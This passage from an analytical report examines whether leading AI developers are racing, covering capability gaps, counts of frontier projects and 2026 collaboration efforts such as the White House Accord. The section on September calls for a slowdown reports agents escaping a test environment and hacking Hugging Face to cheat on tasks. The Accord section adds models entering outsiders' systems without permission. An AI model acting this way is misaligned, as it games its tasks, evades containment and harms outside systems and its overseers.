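The two autumn results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The October result is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A gap of six to seven months is at the upper end of the institute's summer range, but the tests were different, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

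Leads among the top American companies are shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when another model first overtook GPT-4, and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks.

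These figures describe models, though, and a company can replace its own leading model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led for exactly seven weeks in the spring of 2026 before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it. So the median understates how long *companies* stay ahead. Applying the strict rule to the scores Epoch AI published that May gives the gap between companies. On 1 May 2026 OpenAI led with 159.4. Google's best released model scored 156.6, a level the frontier had passed eight weeks earlier. Anthropic's scored 156.2, which put it ten weeks behind. The 0.4-point difference between Google and Anthropic is far too small to be meaningful.

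All these gaps are well within the 2020 definition's two-year limit. The longest is 14 months, and the typical gap between the United States and China could be three times its measured length and still be under two years. An ordinary measurement error is therefore unlikely to change whether the gaps meet this part of the definition. It could easily change the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a rival can catch up while the leader spends six months testing, because the estimates for China and for open-weight models range from below six months to above it.

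### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores cover released models, but a company may use a better one internally for months. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it, although scaling01 notes that this may have been an earlier version. The public could first use a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, in June, about three and a half months after staff got access. That delay is nearly as long as the gap Epoch AI measured between open and closed models.

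Delays distort a measured gap only if they differ between the two sides. Suppose the leader holds its model back for h₁ months after finishing it and the follower for h₂ months. Then

true gap = public gap + h₁ − h₂

If both developers wait three months to release a finished model, the public gap is correct. If the leader waits three and a half months and the follower two weeks, a public gap of five months means a true gap of eight. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and guesses that this adds about a month. A model that its developer never releases doesn't appear in the public figures.

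Internal models can also change the order of the leaders. On released models, Anthropic was third of the three big American companies on 1 May 2026. With Mythos Preview included, at scaling01's estimated score of 161, it was probably first. Public scores would therefore have wrongly put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Even the revised order might be wrong, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what internal models it had that day.

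METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published some evidence on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Its November 2026 graph of Anthropic's models included several unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) noticed that two of these had the same dates as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, the comparison is little evidence about the harder case, in which a company finishes an entirely new model and doesn't release it.

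### Copying and worn-out tests

A developer that is behind can stay close by imitating the leader. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, or uses the stronger one to grade its own model's answers. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such efforts to Chinese companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation helps them. scaling01 observes that since about autumn 2025 the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but it could also be because repeating a known method is easier than discovering one, or because scaling01 looked at the two Chinese companies that were improving fastest.

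When one project copies a rival's outputs, the measured gap can still be correct under the 2020 definition, which concerns how close the projects' technology is, because a good copy counts as close. But the gap is then a less reliable guide to the future. A project that relies on copying can hardly overtake its rival that way, and it loses its source if the rival stops releasing its best models. Two projects could be four months apart for years and then move much further apart during a single year of secrecy.

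Projects can look closer than they are because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models fall further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones. It gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100%, which researchers call saturation. In the earlier example, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, two models at 150 and 158 should score 50% and 69%. Two models at 190 and 198 are just as far apart in capability, but they should score 98.2% and 99.2%, and a few badly written questions can produce a one-point difference. The gap between strong models therefore seems to vanish on a saturated benchmark, even if their capabilities still differ.

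New, harder benchmarks restore the difference, so Epoch AI keeps adding them; seven of those it added in early summer 2026 feed into the ECI. But building a test that takes a skilled person weeks to complete is slow and expensive, and models keep improving in the meantime. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Those abilities also matter most for the approach to superintelligence.

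### When progress speeds up

The amount of progress made in a month varies, although everything so far has treated it as fixed. At the pace before April 2024, a gap of 8 ECI points took nearly a year to cross, and at the later pace it took about six months.

The pace may have roughly doubled again, at least at one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates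 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

The uncertainty is large. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this range. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to limit information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's version of the index also relies mainly on internal benchmarks, so a point on it is not equivalent to a point on the public ECI.

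A doubling has a simple effect on the gap between two projects. If both improve at r points a year and one trails the other by T years, the difference in capability is

gap in points = r × T

If two projects each gain 15 points a year on the ECI, a follower six months behind the leader scores 7.5 points lower. If both speed up to 30 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the gap doubles to 15 points, which would have been a full year's lag at the old speed. The leader's practical advantage may not double, because ECI points don't correspond to any fixed amount of useful work or military strength.

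The 2020 definition allows close rivals to be up to two years apart, which would be a gap of 60 points at 30 points a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three years apart, differ by only about 33 points.

So far this assumes that all developers accelerate together, but METR's figures don't establish this. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In scaling01's July trend lines, which use the public ECI, Anthropic gains 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, while OpenAI and Moonshot each gain about 14. The 25-point figure depends heavily on a single estimated score.

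If only the leader accelerates, the gap grows in months as well as in points, and the backward-looking and forward-looking measures no longer match. Suppose both projects improve at 15 points a year, with the follower six months behind, until the leader doubles its speed. A year later, the leader is 22.5 points ahead. It passed the follower's current level nine months ago, so the backward-looking gap is nine months. The forward-looking gap is eighteen months, because the follower needs that long to reach the leader's current level at its own speed.

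On those assumptions, the forward-looking gap takes a year and a half to reach two years, and the backward-looking gap takes three and a half. For the two years in between, the projects are outside the two-year limit by the forward-looking measure but still within it by the backward-looking one. The 2020 wording, "within 2 years of each others' technology", could refer to either measure.

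## Counting the projects at the cutting edge

The number of projects at the cutting edge on 3 December 2026 was one, three, or at least twelve, depending on what counts as a single project and how far behind the leader a project can be and still count.

### What counts as one project

A project is work under one direction, so Google's two AI teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, counted as one project even before Google merged them in 2023.

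A shared investor should make two companies count as one project only if its stakes are large enough to let it give orders to both. Any investor with money in two rivals might discourage them from competing too hard, but counting every shared investor would group too many companies together. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed the big technology companies that had invested in five AI developers. Microsoft had backed OpenAI and Inflection AI, Nvidia had backed Inflection and Cohere, Salesforce had backed Cohere and Anthropic, and Google's parent company had also backed Anthropic. Together, these links would have made OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a single project at a time when all three were selling rival chatbots.

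Developers that share a supplier still count as separate projects. Two developers that rent computers from the same cloud company make their own decisions, although the company could cut off both at once. Five projects that all depend on one chipmaker are therefore less independent than five with different chipmakers, and a careful count would include a separate record of that dependence.

Countries are a useful unit for counting projects if governments might take over the work, but alliances are an even looser grouping. Although France and the United States are allies, the US government doesn't direct the French developer Mistral. Counting the two countries as one project would assume a joint effort that doesn't exist.

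### Who is close enough to count

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned. It calls a lab "leading" if, in the last two years, the lab has done a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform while producing the model. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so the condition is

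lab's run ≥ largest run so far / 100

This is very generous. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run as of September 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a lab needed only 5 × 10^24 to count as "leading". Leading models had used more than 10^25 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a lab could qualify with less computing power than GPT-4 had needed two and a half years earlier. Such a low threshold is a poor way to find close rivals, though it may suit one of Sempere's own questions, whether any leading lab will lack a safety team, because there it is worse to miss a dangerous lab than to include a harmless one.

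Computing power also measures effort rather than results, and developers often keep the figures secret. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a forecasting question from 2023, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs that April. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have joined the list with roughly ten times as much training compute. Yandex and Hugging Face never became serious contenders, while Moonshot, which was in neither group, had one of the world's best models by October 2026.

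Laws also use computing power, but with fixed thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds duties for developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

More models pass a fixed threshold as training runs grow. Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, though one company can account for many of them. Sempere's threshold rises with the largest run. It will equal the European threshold when someone completes a run of 10^27 operations, and the Californian one when someone reaches 10^28. A fixed threshold suits a law meant to catch dangerous models, because a model doesn't become safer when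 somebody else trains a bigger one. Counting racers requires a moving threshold, because the aim is to identify the projects near the front.

Benchmark scores are closer to what matters, but they make the count depend on the choice of tests. Suppose we count every company within five points of the top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's best model had 58, Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and models from OpenAI and Google each had 53, so the count was at least four (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index with several different tests. With the same models, Anthropic now had 58, OpenAI 57, Google 50 and Moonshot 46, so the count fell to two.

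Even who leads depends on the test. In the second half of November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law.

Counting projects by their time behind the leader has the same weakness, since it is based on the same scores. But it is the only one of these rules that measures the gap in time, as the 2020 definition does, and "within six months" means roughly the same thing on any index, unlike "within five points".

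### How closely the leaders are bunched

The best-known evidence that the top developers are close together comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. If one model scores d points more than another, its expected share of the votes is

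1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which implies that voters would prefer its answers about 76% of the time. By March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481, Alibaba 1,449, DeepSeek 1,424, Mistral 1,416 and Meta 1,335. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI implies that voters would prefer its answers only 53% of the time.

The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, which Stanford HAI reports as a 2.7% lead. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any model's chance of winning a vote. A 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

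The survey's conclusion that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed" is too strong. Two models can be equally pleasant to talk to even if only one can do a week of research, and Chinese models were still several months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. Stanford HAI also cites evidence that some developers do well on Arena partly by adapting their models to it.

Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November, which the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) published in *AI大模型周榜*, shows how badly such scores can mislead. Google led with 1,527, and Meta, last of the eight companies in March, was second with 1,511. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, where the lowest score was 1,501. Anthropic had passed that score by March, so converting Arena scores into time would put OpenAI more than seven months behind. A six-month rule based on Arena would therefore exclude OpenAI, even though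 Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world that week.

### A count for December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) helps with a better count. It gives backward-looking lags for open-weight models, meaning the number of days since the frontier reached the same score, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, Anthropic led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score the frontier had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind.

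OpenAI and Google were much closer. On 27 October the highest score on the new Intelligence Index was 58. By 17 November Google had a model at 60 and OpenAI had one above 60, according to Artificial Analysis. Both companies had beaten the top score from 27 October, so neither can have been more than 37 days behind on 3 December.

Arena is accurate enough for the two-year rule. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 1,405. Any company whose models now score higher is probably less than two years behind.

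| Rule | By company | By country |
|---|---|---|
| Within two years | At least 12: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, ByteDance, Mistral | 3: United States, China, France |
| Within six months | At least 5: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon | 2: United States, China |
| Within three months | At least 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 1: United States |

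The company counts are minimums because several companies are hard to place, and a six-month count of seven or eight would be easy to defend. Meta does very well on Arena, but on 27 October none of its models scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index. xAI was second on Arena in March but outside the top ten in November. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max ranked ninth on Arena for web design, just ahead of a model OpenAI released in September, but only eighteenth for agents.

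Two of the entries are also very close to the cutoffs. On 3 December Moonshot was 93 days behind, two days over the three-month limit of 91, so China didn't count. It would have counted on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights and was 64 days behind. Amazon met the six-month rule by six days, and will drop out within a week unless it releases something better. A forecasting question with such a tight rule could avoid these accidents of timing by using each company's median lag over, say, the previous six months.

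The lags also leave out internal models, which could put any company on the other side of a line.

The choice between counting companies and counting countries matters more as the rule gets tighter. Under the two-year rule there are at least 66 pairs of companies and three pairs of countries, so the 2020 definition has plenty of possible racers either way. Under the three-month rule there are three pairs of companies but no pairs of countries. Someone counting countries would then have to say there is no race, whatever the companies are doing. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) expected six, which is between the numbers of companies under the two rules.

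### What raises or lowers the number

Vipra and Korinek expected high costs to keep the number of leading projects small. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each extra customer costs very little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. If training costs $1 billion and each customer adds $1, a developer with 10 million customers spends $101 per customer, while one with 100 million spends $11. The larger developer can profit at prices that would lose the smaller one money. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several.

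Three years later, at least three companies are within weeks of each other. Demand may be so large that several developers can spread their costs over enough customers, or investors may be covering losses that they will not cover forever. In the second case, the number of companies at the cutting edge could fall suddenly.

Copying and open release increase the number of projects, mostly by adding followers. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, a longer lag than Epoch AI or Raschka found, and notes how steady the lag has been even though open developers have far smaller budgets. Even an 18-month lag is within the limit of a two-year rule.

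Open release also creates a problem for the definition. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December had technology 93 days behind the frontier, so a six-month rule, read literally, would count each of them as a project at the cutting edge. The rule should require a project to have trained its own model.

In the autumn of 2026 American companies and security agencies tried to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes more than two months in which Chinese developers released fast, cheap models but no new flagships. This made many people suspect that they couldn't manage without copying. He treats Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as a counterexample. The release is fair evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is *all* copying, but one model can't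 show how much copying helps, and Moonshot could have gathered useful outputs before the crackdown.

A merger reduces the number of cutting-edge projects only if both parties were at the cutting edge. Some time before 2026, a prediction market listed beside *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* gave a 47% chance that two top labs would merge by the end of 2027.

A government could add a project by starting one from scratch, or remove two by merging three companies into one. The hardware for a new project exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total has since grown to the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But most of the rest is already in use, so a government that wanted to move quickly would have to take chips from other users. It might also act in secret.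 *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040, and warns that China "will probably not tell you directly".

New companies can also reach the cutting edge quickly. xAI started in 2023 and had the largest known training run by September 2025. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding. In November 2025, its 33 forecasters gave a 40% chance to none or one, 45% to two or three, and 12% to four or five. By June 2026, with 41 forecasters, the figures were 50%, 33% and 12%, as shown beside another Metaculus question. The chance of at least two newcomers had dropped from about 60% to 50%. The group of forecasters is small. The question also counts only arrivals, so two newcomers would leave the total number of leading labs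 unchanged if two of today's leaders fell behind.

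## Judging whether the projects compete or collaborate

By nearly all of these counts, at least two projects are close enough to race, so whether they are racing depends mostly on the conduct clause, which requires them to be "competing and not collaborating". In 2026 the leading American companies were doing some of both. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic and Google and the president of OpenAI signed the same safety accord at the White House. That day OpenAI also launched a range of new products, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

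People can support whichever view they prefer by citing the accord as evidence of collaboration or the prospectus as evidence of competition. A scale with a test for each step won't end such disagreements, but it makes them more specific.

### A scale of collaboration

| Step | What the projects do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No cooperation | Each learns about the others only what anyone could learn | Is there any arrangement between them at all? |
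| 1. Shared safety findings or joint statements | They warn each other of dangers or sign the same text | Has one told the other something it would have kept secret, or have both put their names to one position? |
| 2. Common standards and audits | They follow the same safety rules, and outsiders check | Could an auditor find one of them in breach of a rule that binds them all? |
| 3. Agreed limits on speed | They delay or give up work they could have done | Can anyone point to a model or training run that a project held back because of the agreement? |
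| 4. Pooled or merged development | They build together | Can each use the other's best internal model, or does one management direct both? |

At each step a judge should ask whether the arrangement changes how fast a project moves or what its rival can use. The pressure to skip tests falls if the rival has to slow down too, or if the project that falls behind can still use the winner's system. If an arrangement does neither, each project faces the same choice about whether to skip tests as it did before.

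Joint statements hardly ever pass this test, because two companies can sign one without changing which models they train. Sharing a safety finding may even speed up the race. If one company discovers how its models cheat on tests and tells a rival, the rival may fix the same problem in a week instead of three months and release its next model sooner. This probably makes the world safer, but it doesn't end the race between the two companies.

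Audits pass only if failing one costs time. If the auditor writes a critical report and the company releases the model anyway, nothing has slowed down. Even an audit that holds up every release does less than one might think. Suppose the best models gain 30 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each must wait 30 days for its audit. The public then has models that are

30 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2.5 points

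weaker than it would otherwise have had. The shortfall is the same 2.5 points after one year and after five, because the delay moves every release back without reducing the rate of progress. If the projects instead agreed to improve by only 15 points a year, they would be 15 points lower after one year and 30 points lower after two.

Companies can also train their next models while they wait for the auditors. If only some projects accept the delay, the others narrow the gap. For example, if the American leaders had each held back their models for 30 days and Moonshot had not, Moonshot's public lag on 3 December would have been 63 days rather than 93.

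A limit on speed passes if it makes a project slower than it would otherwise have been. A cap of 60 points a year would change nothing, since nobody is improving that fast. At the other extreme, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances altogether while people keep using today's safe applications. Outsiders seldom know how fast a project would have gone without a limit, so they may not be able to tell whether a company that announces it has "slowed down" did so deliberately or is just behind schedule.

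Pooling development changes what a rival can use, but it doesn't necessarily slow anyone down, and two teams that share everything may well go faster. They are no longer rivals, though, so the pair no longer counts as competing. Publishing a model's weights is different because it doesn't require an arrangement between companies. OpenAI can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, as can everyone else, but the two companies have no arrangement with each other.

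An agreement should count only from the day it takes effect, and only for the pairs of projects it covers. A promise that one company makes alone is step 0 because no other company is party to it. It helps to have two people grade the record separately before they compare grades, since "standards" and "limits" are easy to confuse in a press release.

### February to July 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop building more capable models if its safety measures fell behind them, whatever its rivals were doing. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" held the decision against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic was at step 0 on the scale before and after the decision. But the old promise could have slowed the company down without anyone else's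 consent, and a judge who recorded only agreements would miss that loss.

The same month, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. One of its voluntary initiatives was to pool research capabilities across countries. That would be step 4 if the leading projects did it, but nothing obliged them to. The American delegation, led by the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, came to the summit to argue against global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

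In early June an order from President Trump invited developers to give American security agencies early access to models with strong cyberattack skills. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that companies could decline and the government gained no power to block a release. The order also asked companies to share models with the government rather than with each other, so it does not move any pair of companies up the scale.

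The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was the first event of the year to bring together employees of rival frontier AI companies. Its 1,171 signers all worked for such companies and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

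This is step 1, because the signers asked a government to help build tools and no company promised to use them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. His comment suggests that the companies had made little progress.

The statement is better evidence of competition than of collaboration. Its signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Motives are normally the hardest part of a race to establish, but here more than a thousand insiders described the pressure on their employers. They had some reason to exaggerate that pressure, since they were using it to argue for government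 help, but this doesn't explain well why so many people at rival firms signed.

### The September calls for a slowdown

In September the chief executives went further than their employees had. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI might kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Within 24 hours leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

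*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the three parts of Amodei's plan. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. The second part combines steps 2 and 3 of the scale.

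Only the first part led to firm promises. Anthropic promised to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

These were two separate promises, and neither company had to slow down to keep its own. They could still matter a good deal. One company added a precaution because its rival had, which is the reverse of the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Evaluators who work inside both companies could also tell whether each was keeping to a speed limit, and any agreement at step 3 would need that information.

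Amodei also ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing every model before release, perhaps under a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on systems that can build improved versions of themselves would be hardest. His ranking matches the order of the scale, and only the speed limit would certainly slow the leading projects.

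A joint slowdown also faced a legal obstacle, because competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back products. Altman mentioned an antitrust exemption, though he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. Tests and evaluators don't require an exemption, but a pact between competitors to release weaker models might.

Trump rejected the idea. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, and he blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* quotes his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

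China's government disliked the proposal for nearly the opposite reason. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and Beijing called this fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. China was promoting cooperation at the time, but it refused to discuss AI as a contest that others had to stop it from winning.

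By mid-September four rival companies had publicly agreed that they should slow down, but none had agreed to do it. The Council on Foreign Relations' Connor Martin thought the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without assurance that the others wouldn't take advantage. The calls had some financial cost, since AI shares fell that week. But a company that merely wanted to look responsible could have made the same statements as one that wanted a slowdown, so anyone judging the projects should leave both at step 1.

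### The White House Accord

Later in September the American and Chinese governments themselves began to cooperate a little. After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel lets one side warn the other when something goes wrong, which is step 1 by definition. It could be very valuable in a crisis, and it doesn't require either side to slow down.

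The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started thinking about a pledge between American AI companies (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). He pitched the idea that evening and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX instead. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese company took part.

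Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed

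The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and each company must try to stop its models from breaking into other people's systems. Among the signatories, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outsiders' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during tests.

The Accord doesn't give any signatory the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). All four layers operate within a single company or between a company and an auditor it has hired. The only term that connects the rivals is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the six companies could fulfil most of the Accord without speaking to each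 other.

No one could enforce the Accord either. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saw the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei called it "a start" and said that people were still discussing how to address the risks.

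On 4 October Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The commission enforces competition law, so it would be well placed to object to a joint slowdown or to let one go ahead.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on the risks, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

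The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
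| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no date by which the auditor must finish. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. This may be the more useful change, since it gives the rivals one place to settle common rules. But the deadlines cover only each company's own arrangements, not a common standard.

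The Accord is therefore between steps 1 and 2. It would reach step 2 if the auditors held all six companies to the same rules. It would pass the speed question only if auditors could delay a model that failed an audit, and nothing the companies have agreed gives them that power. Formal models have examined how such an accord might change the rivals' incentives.

### November and December

Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's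 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Each side could have meant something different by these phrases, and a judge has no text to check them against. Even a firm promise to keep humans in military decisions would only limit how armies use AI, so a company could comply fully and still build superintelligence as fast as it could.

In December the companies came close to something stronger in one narrow field. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. According to The Jerusalem Post, the task force and the companies repeated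 the government's view at the 3 December meeting that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

Two days later the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

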